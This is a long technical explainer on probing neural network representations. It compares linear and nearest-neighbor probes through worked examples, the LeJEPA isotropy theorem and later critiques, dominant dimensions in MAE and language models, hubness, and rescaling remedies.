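The network can also compensate for a linear map. If the next layer is fully connected, its weights can absorb *A*<sup>−1</sup>, and the outputs stay exactly the same. The function that the network computes therefore does not determine the distances that neighbor probes use, but training does make those distances reproducible. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue against ignoring scale, because networks trained from different random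 starting weights develop similar high-variance directions and so similar distances between examples. Gradient descent is also sensitive to the scale of the features.

### A label that the distances hide

Suppose a layer's first coordinate is −1 for every cat and +1 for every dog. The second coordinate, which might encode the photograph's brightness, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1,000 and doesn't depend on the animal. The reference set contains ten cats and ten dogs.

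For a new dog, the nearest stored dog and the nearest stored cat are each about 50 away in brightness. The cat is also 2 away on the first coordinate, but this only increases its distance to √(50² + 2²), or 50.04. The prediction therefore depends almost entirely on which stored animal is closer in brightness, and a one-neighbor probe is only about a quarter of a percentage point more accurate than a coin flip. A linear probe can put all its weight on the first coordinate and classify every photograph correctly.

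Dividing the second coordinate by 1,000 adds no information, but the one-neighbor probe then makes no mistakes, because two dogs are at most 1 apart while a dog and a cat are at least 2 apart.

More data would also have helped. With 1,000 stored photographs of each animal, the nearest dog is about half a unit away, and the probe is right more than 98% of the time without any rescaling. But if there were a second irrelevant coordinate of the same width, the probe would need about a million photographs of each animal for the nearest dog to be that close.

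Cosine neighbors do surprisingly well on the original, stretched points. Every dog lies to the right of the vertical axis and every cat to the left, so the neighbor at the smallest angle is nearly always the same animal. If we add 100 to every point's first coordinate, the cosine probe also drops to near chance. The shift doesn't affect Euclidean neighbors or the linear probe.

Xu and Liu prove a more general version of this example. If a layer has more features than there are classes, there is always some direction to which the linear probe gives zero weight. Photographs of the same class can spread out any distance in that direction without changing the probe's loss. Xu and Liu saw ResNet-50 move toward this arrangement as it trained on ImageNet, and *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes self-supervised features in similar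 terms.

### Labels that no flat boundary can separate

For the opposite case, let the first coordinate encode the species (cat −1, dog +1) and the second the setting (indoors −1, outdoors +1). The photographs form four tight clusters at the corners of a square. One linear probe can read the species perfectly, and another can do the same for the setting. But suppose the label follows the XOR ("exclusive or") pattern, positive for indoor cats and outdoor dogs and negative for the other two clusters.

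If a linear probe gave positive scores to both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the two scores would add up to 2*b*, so *b* would be positive. But negative scores at the other two corners would require *b* to be negative, so no line can classify all four clusters correctly. The best line cuts off one corner, for an accuracy of 75%.

Logistic regression does not find that line and instead gives every photograph a probability of 0.5. At zero weights, the slope of its loss is proportional to the difference between the two class means. Here both means are at the center of the square, so the slope is zero. Because the loss is convex, zero weights are then the best fit. The linearly usable information is 0 bits, although the layer contains the full 1 bit.

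Small differences in cluster size can change the linear probe's score greatly. If three clusters have 25 training photographs each and the fourth has 24, the probe gets the three larger clusters right and scores 75% on a balanced test set. If the fourth has 26, the probe gets only that cluster right and scores 25%. A one-neighbor probe scores 100% in all these cases and needs only one stored photograph per cluster.

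Linear probes also do poorly on concentric rings. If the cats lie on a circle of radius 1 and the dogs on a circle of radius 3 with the same center, the class means coincide again, so logistic regression ends at chance. The best line is tangent to the inner ring and classifies about 70% of the points correctly. With five evenly spaced stored points on each ring, a single nearest neighbor by Euclidean distance gives the right label everywhere on both rings. Nearest neighbors by cosine similarity fail if the shared center is the origin, because the rings then differ only in vector length.

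For a linear probe that minimizes squared error, Xu and Liu derive the lowest possible loss exactly. With *C* classes of equal size it is

$$\min_{W,b} L = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2C} - \frac{1}{2C}\,\text{Tr}\left[\Sigma_T^{\dagger}\,\Sigma_B\right]$$

where Σ<sub>*B*</sub> is the covariance of the class means, Σ<sub>*T*</sub> is the covariance of all the features, † marks the (pseudo-)inverse, and Tr adds up the diagonal. Only the spread of the class means, compared with the total spread in the same directions, affects the loss. In the brightness example the trace is 1 and the loss is 0. For the XOR clusters and the rings the trace is 0, and the loss is ¼, the same as for guessing.

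Two-dimensional drawings make linear probes look weaker than they are. With *d* features, a flat boundary can split *d* + 1 clusters in any way, unless their centers lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension. This is because the conditions *w* · μ<sub>*i*</sub> + *b* = *y*<sub>*i*</sub> on the cluster centers are *d* + 1 equations in *d* + 1 unknowns. A linear probe on 512 features can therefore, in principle, separate a class made of a hundred scattered clusters from the rest. The same algebra lets a linear probe fit arbitrary labels when it has as many features as training photographs. Extra dimensions tend to hurt the neighbor probe, as the brightness example showed.

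Scattered clusters cause a different problem for the neighbor probe, which can fail on them if *k* is too large. Suppose each XOR cluster has five stored photographs. With *k* = 9, five of the nine votes come from the query's own cluster, so the vote is correct. With *k* = 11, six votes come from the two adjacent corners, which both have the opposite label, so a plain vote is wrong for every query. It stays wrong up to *k* = 19. In general, *k* is safe if it is less than twice the number of stored examples in the query's cluster. If the roughly 1,200 training photographs of an ImageNet class form 60 equal clusters, each cluster has about 20, so *k* = 20 is safe and *k* = 200 may not be.

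A weighted vote helps if the clusters are far apart. At the temperature of 0.07 that Wu and colleagues used, a neighbor from an adjacent corner of the square gets less than a millionth of the weight of one from the query's own cluster. When the clusters are closer together, the weights differ much less, and a large *k* can still cause errors.

Both probes can fail on the same data. If we add a coordinate that runs from 0 to 1,000 to the XOR clusters and keep only a few stored examples, both probes' accuracy is close to chance, even though the features still determine every label.

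### Penalties and early stopping

A linear probe ignores stretching only if it has no penalty and training continues to the minimum of the loss. Many real linear probes fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

A penalty makes the scale of the features matter. If a direction becomes ten times wider, its weight can be ten times smaller, which cuts its contribution to the penalty by a factor of 100. A linear probe can therefore fit labels that depend on wide directions with a smaller penalty than labels that depend on narrow ones. Doubling all the features also has an effect, since it is equivalent to dividing λ by four, and in this one respect a penalized linear probe is more sensitive to geometry than a neighbor probe.

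*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) analyzes which arrangements of points suit ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the features, using a squared-error loss and a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights. Let *v<sub>j</sub>* be the spread of the training features along their *j*-th principal direction, measured as the sum of their squared values. On average, the fitted weight in that direction is smaller than the true weight by a fraction λ/(*v<sub>j</sub>* + λ).

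With λ = 0.1 and a total spread of 2 across two directions, isotropic features have a spread of 1 in each direction, and the probe loses 9% of the weight whatever the task. If the features are anisotropic, with spreads of 1.9 and 0.1, the probe loses 5% when the target depends on the wide direction and 50% when it depends on the narrow one. According to Balestriero and LeCun's first lemma, for any anisotropic features there is some task on which the bias is larger than with isotropic features of the same total spread. But the anisotropic features in this example are better when the target depends on the wide direction.

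Their second lemma drops the penalty and considers how much the fitted weights vary with random noise in the targets. If the noise has variance σ², the variances of the weights add up to

$$\sigma^2 \sum_j \frac{1}{v_j}$$

which is 2σ² for the isotropic features and 10.5σ² for the anisotropic ones. This seems to contradict the earlier proof that stretching does not affect a linear probe without a penalty. There is no contradiction, because the lemma is about weights and the proof is about predictions. The most uncertain weight multiplies a feature that hardly varies. Added up over the training points, the variance of the predictions is σ² times the number of features in both cases. The second lemma therefore matters to someone who wants to interpret the weights, but it gives no reason to expect lower accuracy from an unpenalized probe.

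Early stopping acts much like a penalty. As Kornblith and colleagues note, gradient descent learns first along the directions with the largest variance, so a probe that stops early depends on the scale of its inputs. In the brightness example, the irrelevant coordinate has a variance of about 83,000. With a squared-error loss, gradient descent diverges unless the step size is below about 2/83,000, even if we center the features. At that step size, 100 steps bring the weight on the first coordinate only about 0.2% of the way to its final value. Any chance pattern in the brightness of the 20 training photographs will easily outweigh that coordinate's contribution. A linear probe that stops there can have near-chance accuracy, even though this example should favor it.

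### The best arrangement for an unknown task

LeJEPA is a self-supervised training method for image networks. One part of its loss pulls together the vectors for different crops of the same image. The other part, called SIGReg, pushes the distribution of all the vectors toward an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud that is equally wide in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun justify this target with a theorem that it is the best arrangement for a probe when nobody knows the task in advance.

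The theorem covers two variants of the usual neighbor probe. One averages the labels of all stored points within a fixed radius *r* of the query. The other, the kernel probe, averages all the stored labels with weights that decrease with distance from the query.

Let *p* be the density of the points, *d* the number of features, and η the label function that the probe tries to estimate, such as the probability of "dog". For a small radius, the systematic error at a query *q* is approximately

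$$\text{Bias}(q) \approx \frac{r^2}{d+2}\left(\nabla\eta(q)\cdot\nabla\log p(q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\eta(q)\right)$$

In the first term, ∇ is the slope. If the points get denser toward the right, more than half of the neighbors lie on the right. If dogs also get more common toward the right, the average overstates the probability of "dog". The second term comes from the curvature of η and remains even when the points are evenly spread.

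The next step is to square the bias and average it over all queries and all possible tasks. Balestriero and LeCun assume that tasks have no preferred direction, so the slope of η is equally likely to point anywhere and has the same average square, τ², along each axis. The part of the result that they use to compare arrangements is

$$\frac{r^4}{(d+2)^2}\,\tau^2 J(p), \qquad J(p) = \int \lVert\nabla\log p(z)\rVert^2\, p(z)\, dz$$

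*J*(*p*) is the Fisher information, which is large when the density has steep slopes. By a classical inequality, it is at least Σ 1/*v<sub>j</sub>*, where *v<sub>j</sub>* now stands for the variance along each principal direction, and only a Gaussian reaches this minimum. If the total variance is fixed, the sum is smallest when all the variances are equal. In two dimensions with a total variance of 2, a Gaussian with equal variances has a Fisher information of 2, and one with variances of 1.9 and 0.1 has 10.5. For the kernel probe, the theorem's upper bound on the squared bias also grows with *J*(*p*), so the isotropic Gaussian is the best arrangement by this criterion for both probes.

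The theorem requires a fixed total variance because otherwise a larger cloud would always do better. It also requires a smooth density over the whole space and a smooth label function. The curvature of η contributes an error of the same order, *r*<sup>4</sup>, and it drops out of the comparison only if it is the same on average for every arrangement and unrelated to the slopes.

The most important point for interpreting the result is that it averages over tasks. Suppose each of the XOR clusters is a small Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their Fisher information is about 200, while an isotropic Gaussian with the same total variance has about 2. The clusters are a hundred times worse by the theorem's criterion, yet the neighbor probe reads their label perfectly. The criterion also counts all the tasks whose labels change within a cluster, and tight clusters are bad for those tasks.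 But people usually train networks hoping that the clusters will match the labels they care about.

The theorem also covers only bias. For the kernel probe, Balestriero and LeCun argue separately that the variance does not depend on the arrangement. But their formula adds up the label noise over the whole space. If the points follow a Gaussian and the noise is constant, that total is infinite, so the approximation must fail in the sparse outer regions.

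### Replies from 2026

Several papers have questioned the assumption that tasks have no preferred direction. *MM-LeJEPA* (Bai, Gong and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a matrix that describes how strongly tasks depend on each direction and on each pair of directions. In networks that process both sound and video, many tasks depend on content that appears in both, such as a guitar that is visible and audible, so the best arrangement is a Gaussian in which the sound and video features are correlated. The formula also implies that if the average squared slope of the tasks is four times as large in one direction as in another, that direction should get twice the variance. The result that an isotropic arrangement is best thus follows directly from the assumption that tasks are isotropic, and *Sharp Regret Bounds and a Task-Covariance Correction for Spectral Representation Learning* (2026) notes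 that real families of tasks rarely are.

In *SPHERE-JEPA*, Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues (2026) object to the fixed radius because the usual probe fixes *k* instead. Its radius therefore grows where the density *p* of points is low, which multiplies the squared bias by *p*<sup>−4/*d*</sup>. They also consider the worst task rather than the average one. The best density for the neighbor probe is then uniform on a sphere or any other closed surface of finite size. For a smooth density that covers all of space, including any Gaussian, the main term of the worst-case error is unbounded.

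They trained networks with a uniform sphere as the target and compared them with LeJEPA. The table gives the accuracy of both probes in percent.

| Data and network | Linear, sphere | Linear, Gaussian | Neighbors, sphere | Neighbors, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT-B/14 | 61.0 | 59.2 | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-Tiny | 71.9 | 70.7 | 69.0 | 67.4 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 67.6 |
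| Galaxy10, ResNet-50 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 68.7 | 70.6 |

The sphere scores higher than the Gaussian with the two transformers (ViT) and lower with the two ResNets. On full ImageNet it improves the linear score but not the neighbor score, even though, according to the theory, the Gaussian's main flaw is that it harms neighbor probes. The sphere was clearly better in a test of finding another view of the same texture among similar ones, with a mean average precision of 91.8% against 85.5%.

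These mixed results are less surprising given how similar the two targets are in high dimensions. In a standard Gaussian with 256 dimensions, the size used in these experiments, over 99% of the points lie between 14 and 18 units from the center, so the cloud is close to a spherical shell. Both methods also apply their target to the output of a small extra network, the projection head, while the probes read the layer before it. Even a perfect Gaussian or sphere at the head's output would not guarantee either shape in that earlier layer.

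Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that LeJEPA does not reach its target, an isotropic Gaussian. SIGReg, the part of the loss that tests for this target, checks batches of vectors along random directions and can miss large gaps. When Das and Chaudhari optimized batches of 256 vectors to pass the test while confining them to 32 of 64 dimensions, 90% of the batches passed. They also found that SIGReg conflicts with the other part of the loss, which pulls crops of an image together. That part penalizes disagreement between crops more when vectors are long, so it favors short vectors for ambiguous images, whose crops disagree most. This conflicts with SIGReg's target because a vector's length is independent of its direction in an isotropic Gaussian.

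On ImageNet-100, a linear probe scored 78.9% with SIGReg and 80.0% with a stricter regularizer that enforced the Gaussian more closely. Dropping the requirement that length and direction be independent raised the score to 81.0%. The first gain supports LeJEPA's target, while the second counts against it. But the last version still spreads directions evenly and keeps the variance nearly equal in all of them, so it fits the lemmas about linear probes well enough. It no longer has the exact Gaussian shape, which only the theorem about neighbor and kernel probes requires.

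Simulations provide some support for the Gaussian. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), a linear map recovered the hidden variables behind the data most accurately when those variables were Gaussian.

In *LocaLeJEPA*, Tandon, Borgi, Balestriero and colleagues (2026) point out that a continuous network cannot turn a bounded set of images into a Gaussian, which extends to infinity. They instead sort each batch into clusters and spread the points evenly within each one, without restricting where the clusters lie. This method outperformed LeJEPA with both linear and neighbor probes on every dataset they tested. A version with a single cluster also beat LeJEPA on three kinds of network, so at least part of the gain came from the even spread rather than the clusters.

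## Why do nearest-neighbor probes fail on some trained networks?

In some trained networks, a few dimensions vary so much that they almost entirely determine which stored examples are closest, as brightness did in the artificial example with 20 photographs. If these dimensions have little to do with the label, a nearest-neighbor probe can fail on features that a linear probe reads well.

### Masked autoencoders

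The best-documented case is the masked autoencoder (MAE), an image network that learns without labels by reconstructing hidden parts of photographs. *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2024) compared it with four other vision transformers, networks that cut an image into small square patches and produce a vector for each one. SimMIM also learns by reconstructing hidden pixels. DINO and DINOv2 learn mainly by matching the features of different crops of the same photograph, and the last network learned from ImageNet labels.

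Vanyan and colleagues used a one-neighbor probe and a linear softmax probe to label each patch of street photographs from the Cityscapes collection as road, car, sky and so on. They used only 72 photographs for training, but each gave 32 tiles of 196 patches, so the reference set for most of the networks held about 450,000 vectors of 768 numbers. They trained both probes on the same vectors and tested both probes on 30 other photographs.

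Each probe's score is its mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the intersection over union is the number of patches that both the probe and the human labels assign to the class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. If people marked 30 patches as "car", the probe marked 40, and 20 patches were marked by both, the score for cars is 20/50, or 0.4. The mIoU is the average over classes, so a probe that labels everything "road" does very badly. The table also includes results on ADE20K, a more varied set of scenes with many more classes.

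| Network | Linear, Cityscapes | Neighbors, Cityscapes | Linear, ADE20K | Neighbors, ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.375 | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.006 |
| SimMIM | 0.156 | 0.075 | 0.032 | 0.006 |
| DINO | 0.383 | 0.345 | 0.070 | 0.055 |
| DINOv2 | 0.590 | 0.496 | 0.161 | 0.136 |
| Supervised | 0.330 | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.053 |

With a linear probe, MAE is almost as good as DINO. With a neighbor probe, its score is a sixth of DINO's.

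Vanyan and colleagues then computed the variance of each of the 768 dimensions. The variances were fairly even in DINO and the supervised network, but in MAE and SimMIM a few were very large and many were close to zero. For two independently chosen patches with features *h* and *r*, the average squared Euclidean distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - r\rVert^2 = 2\sum_j \sigma_j^2$$

where σ<sub>*j*</sub>² is the variance of dimension *j*. A dimension with 30% of the variance therefore accounts for 30% of the average squared distance, whether or not it has anything to do with the label.

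Removing the 10 dimensions with the highest variance raised MAE's nearest-neighbor score on Cityscapes from 0.058 to 0.170, and removing 200 raised it to 0.295. Removing more than 200 made both probes worse. Those 200 dimensions held nearly all of the variance, but the linear probe did as well on Cityscapes without them. On ADE20K, removing them lowered the linear probe's score from 0.066 to 0.056, so they are useful for some tasks.

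The comparison between the two probes is less fair than it appears in the table. MAE's linear probe was preceded by a batch normalization layer, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The neighbor probe had only the layer normalization that all five networks apply to their output. Layer normalization rescales the numbers within one vector and then multiplies each dimension by a learned constant, so it doesn't equalize the variances of the dimensions.

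Batch normalization raised the linear probe's score 2.5-fold, from about 0.15 to 0.375. When Vanyan and colleagues passed the features through the same layer before searching for neighbors, the neighbor score improved by almost as much as it had from removing 200 dimensions, which puts it a little under 0.3. Most of the original sixfold gap therefore came from rescaling the features for only the linear probe.

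Rescaling shouldn't help an unpenalized linear probe that reaches the minimum of its loss, so the large gain suggests that this probe stopped well short of that minimum. Batch normalization also improved SimMIM's neighbor score but made its linear score considerably worse, so Vanyan and colleagues left the layer out for SimMIM. The layer may have amplified noise in SimMIM's many nearly constant dimensions.

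It is still unclear why MAE has these high-variance dimensions. They depend more on the network than on the dataset, since 196 of the 200 highest-variance dimensions on Cityscapes were also in the top 200 on ADE20K, and 192 were in the top 200 on satellite images. When Vanyan and colleagues set them to zero, MAE's own decoder reconstructed images slightly less accurately, with the squared error rising from 0.163 to 0.199. Setting the 200 lowest-variance dimensions to zero raised it to 1.173, so high variance does not indicate importance even for reconstruction, the task MAE was trained on.

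Nearest-neighbor probes may fail partly because some networks strongly encode each patch's position. In *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026) looked for principal components that respond in the same way to real photographs and to synthetic noise. Every network they tested that had been trained to predict hidden patches had at least two strong components of this kind, which encoded a patch's horizontal and vertical position. DINO and a supervised network had none as strong. *Training-free Cross-domain Few-shot Segmentation via Robust Semantic Representation and Matching* (2026) found that position-sensitive dimensions account for a large share of the variance in DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2.

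Suppressing these components helped neighbor probes only a little. MAE's mIoU on ADE20K rose from 0.119 to 0.127, and DINOv3's from 0.438 to 0.446. Even before suppression, MAE's score was about 20 times the one in the table above. Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues used cosine similarity, 30 neighbors and far more training images, and nobody has separated the effects of these choices. Vanyan and colleagues observed near-total failure specifically with a raw one-neighbor probe and few training images, so their result may not be typical of neighbor probes on MAE.

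Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues avoided trained probes because these can adapt to the unwanted components and hide the problem. Batch normalization, which is common in linear probes, can also hide the problem. *DINOv3* (2025), for example, uses batch normalization when testing patch features on segmentation and depth estimation. Comparing a linear score with a neighbor score therefore requires first checking whether both probes received the same input values.

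### Dominant dimensions in language models

Language models have similar dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine similarity of two word vectors into one contribution per dimension:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

In two layers of XLNet, a language model with 768 dimensions, a single dimension accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity between words, measured over 500,000 random pairs from Wikipedia.

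A high average similarity alone would not harm a neighbor probe. If one dimension is large but nearly constant, it pushes all similarities toward 1 without much affecting their order. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the top dimension and measured how much of the variance in the old similarities the new ones explained. The result was 3% in the last layer of XLNet, 5% in the second-to-last layer of BERT, and 99.8% in Word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector. In those layers of XLNet and BERT, one dimension out of 768 had determined which pairs of words looked similar.

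These dimensions reacted mostly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Setting them to zero hardly changed the predictions of XLNet and GPT-2, so a nearest-neighbor probe on these models may mainly measure something that barely affects their output.

More recent work calls the largest of these values *massive activations*. They occur in a few dimensions at a few positions, and they create attention sinks, which are tokens (words or word pieces) that attract attention regardless of their content. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the middle layers of ten language models and found that the first principal component held between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance. In GPT-2, it held 97%.

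A share this high doesn't always ruin a neighbor search, because a handful of extreme tokens can produce most of the variance while the rest are spread out normally. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduced the share from 97% to 3%, so a neighbor probe on the other tokens should be largely unaffected. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% without the first token, so leaving it out doesn't work for every model.

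Averaging over tokens can spread the problem to whole texts. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), a single early token pushed the cosine similarity between the averaged vectors of almost any two words, even random ones, to about 1.000, so the researchers excluded that position. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), which compares how Gemma models represent negation in different languages, set the dimension causing the problem to zero before computing similarities.

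Changing the architecture may not prevent the outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small language models with a separate, protected channel for their answer. This channel should have made the outliers unnecessary, but the models developed the same kind of outlier inside it.

### Hubs

Neighbor probes can also have trouble when no dimension dominates. In spaces with many dimensions, some stored points become *hubs*, which are among the nearest neighbors of very many other points, while other points are almost never among them. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) counted how often each point appears in the neighbor lists of the others. With five neighbors in each list, the average count is exactly five. For 10,000 points from a standard Gaussian, the counts were almost symmetric around five in 3 dimensions, with a skewness of 0.12.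 The skewness was 2.1 in 20 dimensions and 19 in 100.

Hubs arise because points near the center are closer to everything. For a query *q* and a stored point *x*,

$$\lVert q - x\rVert^2 = \lVert q\rVert^2 + \lVert x\rVert^2 - 2\,q\cdot x$$

The first term is the same for all stored points. In 100 dimensions, ‖*x*‖² is about 100 with a standard deviation of 14, so a point two standard deviations below average has a value of 72, an advantage of 28 over an average point for every query. The last term, which depends on the query, typically varies by only about 20. In 3 dimensions the advantage can't exceed 3, even for a point at the center, and with 10,000 points most queries have much closer neighbors in their own region.

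A nearest-neighbor probe copies a hub's label to many queries, so one mislabelled or atypical hub can cause many errors. Radovanović and colleagues gave less weight to votes from points that often appeared as neighbors of points with a different label, which made nearest-neighbor classification more accurate on the six datasets they show. However, among 50 datasets, the ones with stronger hubs did not have more neighbors with the wrong label overall. Hubs concentrate the errors in a few stored points, and they reduce accuracy most where the classes already overlap.

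Those datasets were mostly measurements and word counts, but features from trained networks have hubs too. *GICDM* (2026) examined several image networks and found the weakest effect in DINOv2 on ImageNet. Even there, 10% of the images never appeared in any list of five nearest neighbors, compared with under 1% in data without hubs. A probe with *k* = 5 would make little use of those images' labels.

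There is less evidence about how much accuracy a neighbor probe loses this way. When Vanyan and colleagues blurred the Cityscapes test images, MAE's neighbor probe gave all patches the same label, usually "vegetation" or "sky", even with the weakest blur. This could happen if blurring shifts every query along a dominant dimension toward the same few stored patches, but they did not count how often each patch was chosen. *Contrastive Object Detection Using Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2021) found that rescaling each dimension to unit variance, a standard remedy for hubs, did not improve object detection.

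### Rescaling before the search

Researchers can change the features in several ways before searching for neighbors. Each change replaces the network's own scale with a different assumption about which directions matter.

| Remedy | Assumption | When it amplifies noise |
|---|---|---|
| z-scoring | every dimension matters equally | some dimensions are nearly constant |
| Unit length | only direction matters | some vectors are very short |
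| Dropping dimensions or components | the widest ones are irrelevant | what remains is mostly noise |
| Whitening | every direction matters equally | some directions are nearly constant, or data are few |
| Learned linear map | the training labels or pairs show what matters | the map overfits |

**z-scoring** subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed on the reference set. This fixes the brightness example, much as dividing the brightness by 1,000 did. But suppose the features also include 100 dimensions of tiny random noise. Before z-scoring, they have no effect. Afterwards, they make the squared distance vary by about 25 from one stored photograph to the next, while the difference between a cat and a dog adds only 4, so the probe is close to chance again.

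Timkey and van Schijndel compared several remedies by how well the resulting similarities matched human judgments of word similarity, and z-scoring did best overall. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary too much. However, z-scoring treats each dimension separately, so if ten dimensions are copies of one irrelevant feature, that feature still counts ten times.

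Scaling to **unit length** divides each vector by its own length, after which Euclidean and cosine neighbors are the same. Every number in a vector is divided by the same factor, so a dimension that was a thousand times larger than the others still is. Cosine neighbors did well in the brightness example only because it had a single irrelevant coordinate. With two, the angle would depend mostly on their ratio.

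Parupudi (2026) tested this in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* on 19 text encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into a vector. The study compared similarity scores for pairs of sentences with human labels. In nine encoders with strongly uneven variances, cosine similarity did worse than measures that limit the influence of large values, such as comparing the rank order of the numbers in two vectors. Scaling all vectors to unit length first left this disadvantage almost unchanged. Such scaling doesn't necessarily remove hubs either, according to *Hubs and Hyperspheres* (2023), though centering the features on the sphere reduces them.

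Dropping dimensions worked for MAE, and Parupudi found a similar effect after removing the top ten principal components. In the nine encoders with unevenly spread variance, the average correlation between cosine similarity and the human labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions did little to close the gap between cosine and the other measures. In the ten encoders with evenly spread variance, removing the top components lowered the correlation by 0.014 because the highest-variance directions contained useful information.

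People usually choose how many dimensions to drop by looking at labelled results, as with the 200 for MAE. Ordinary principal component analysis makes the opposite assumption and keeps the directions with the most variance, so using it to speed up a neighbor search on MAE would discard the useful dimensions first. It also does little about hubs. Radovanović and colleagues found that they persisted until so few components remained that the data started to lose real structure.

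**Whitening** gives every direction the same variance, including directions that combine several dimensions. If μ is the mean of the features and Σ their covariance matrix, the new features are

$$\tilde{h} = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$$

Whitening the features removes the neighbor probe's dependence on stretching. If we apply any invertible linear map to the features and then whiten them, the result differs from the whitened originals only by a rotation or reflection, so all distances are the same. A neighbor probe on whitened features is therefore invariant to the same transformations as an ideal linear probe.

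A drawback of whitening is that a direction with almost no variance counts as much as any other, and small reference sets make this worse. With 512 features and at most 513 stored photographs, whitening generally places all the photographs at exactly the same distance from each other. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ limits how much whitening amplifies low-variance directions, but it brings back another setting to choose.

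*Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning* (Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth, 2024) uses whitening as the last layer of image encoders and reports gains of 1–5% with both linear and nearest-neighbor probes. Since whitening does not affect an ideal linear probe's accuracy, the linear gains must come from easier fitting or from a change in what the network learned.

**A learned linear map** replaces *h* with *Mh*, where *M* is a matrix fitted to bring examples with the same label together. In the brightness example, *M* could remove the brightness. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) fits such a map by regression and argues that the map also produces fewer hubs because it reduces the spread of the stored points.

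A neighbor probe that uses a map learned from labels, however, is partly a trained probe. It has to be refitted for new labels, and like a linear probe, it can fit even random labels if there are as many features as training photographs. The map can also discard information that the untrained probe would have used. For example, if *M* consists of the weights of a logistic regression fitted to the XOR clusters, it is zero and sends all four clusters to the same point. A high score after such a map shows only that some linear transformation makes the label easy to find by distance, not that the network already arranges its features that way.

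### Neighbors shared between models

The same distinction matters when researchers use neighbors to test whether different networks learn similar representations. Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026), in *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, used images of 16,384 astronomical objects and 16 models from five families. For each of 3,277 objects not used for fitting, they found the ten nearest neighbors by cosine similarity in two sets of features and computed the share that appeared in both lists. Chance agreement is 0.3%.

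Given the same images, pairs of models from different families shared an average of 5.0% of their nearest neighbors. Hoy and colleagues then fitted a ridge regression to predict one model's features from the other's and searched for neighbors again. The shared percentage increased for all 101 pairs, to an average of about 11%.

They also compared each model's features for the same objects across two sky surveys, which differ in resolution, depth and color filters. A linear map from one survey's features to the other's raised the agreement from 2.2% to 4.2%. Rotation and uniform scaling can't change cosine neighbors, and removing the shift from the fitted map made almost no difference, so the gain came from stretching some directions more than others. Typically, about 5% of the map's directions were enough for 90% of the gain. Reducing the features to 256 principal components without fitting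 a map raised the agreement only to about 2.4%.

The gain from the map also tended to grow with model size, in all five families when mapping in one direction and in four of the five in the other. As the models grew, the similarity of their mapped representations across surveys therefore increased faster than the similarity of their original neighborhoods. A researcher would underestimate how much the representations have in common by looking only at the original neighbors, and would overestimate how similar their distances are by looking only at the mapped features.

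Fitting the map took no class labels, but it did require pairs of vectors known to belong to the same object, so it is also a form of training. Even with the map, two models shared only about one neighbor in ten. One linear map may be too simple to relate them. Neighbor lists are also unstable in high dimensions, where, as *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out, distances can be so similar that a little noise changes which points are closest.

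## How are the two probes used to score self-supervised image models?

A network trained on labelled photographs can be scored by the share of new photographs it labels correctly. A self-supervised network doesn't learn to predict labels, so its training produces only a loss on an artificial task, and that loss can be low even when the features are useless. For example, SimSiam trains a network to produce matching vectors for two random crops of the same photograph. A network that produced the same vector for every photograph would match the crops perfectly, but its vectors couldn't be used to tell photographs apart.

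De Plaen, Jha and colleagues came close to this outcome in *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective*. They trained BYOL, a relative of SimSiam, to match two copies of a photograph. When they hid a random region in only one copy, a linear probe on the resulting network reached 46.8% accuracy on ImageNet. When they hid regions in both copies, accuracy fell to 3.4%, even though the loss still rewarded a good match.

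Losses are hard to compare across methods. MAE's loss is the squared error on masked pixels, while DINO's measures disagreement between the outputs for different crops of an image. Researchers therefore freeze the trained network and measure how well a probe can predict labels that were not used to train it, usually those of ImageNet.

Fine-tuning the whole network on labels is another option, but it changes the features and can hide large differences between networks. In *Masked Swingers*, Fuller, Lowe and colleagues (2026) compared MAE with two variants that reconstruct a photograph partly from a summary of a differently cropped and colored copy. Half-Swingers uses the other copy's summary half of the time, and Full-Swingers always uses it. After fine-tuning, MAE, Half-Swingers and Full-Swingers scored 83.0%, 83.1% and 83.1% on ImageNet. With a linear probe on frozen features, they scored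 65.0%, 63.9% and 54.2%.

### How the two scores became a pair

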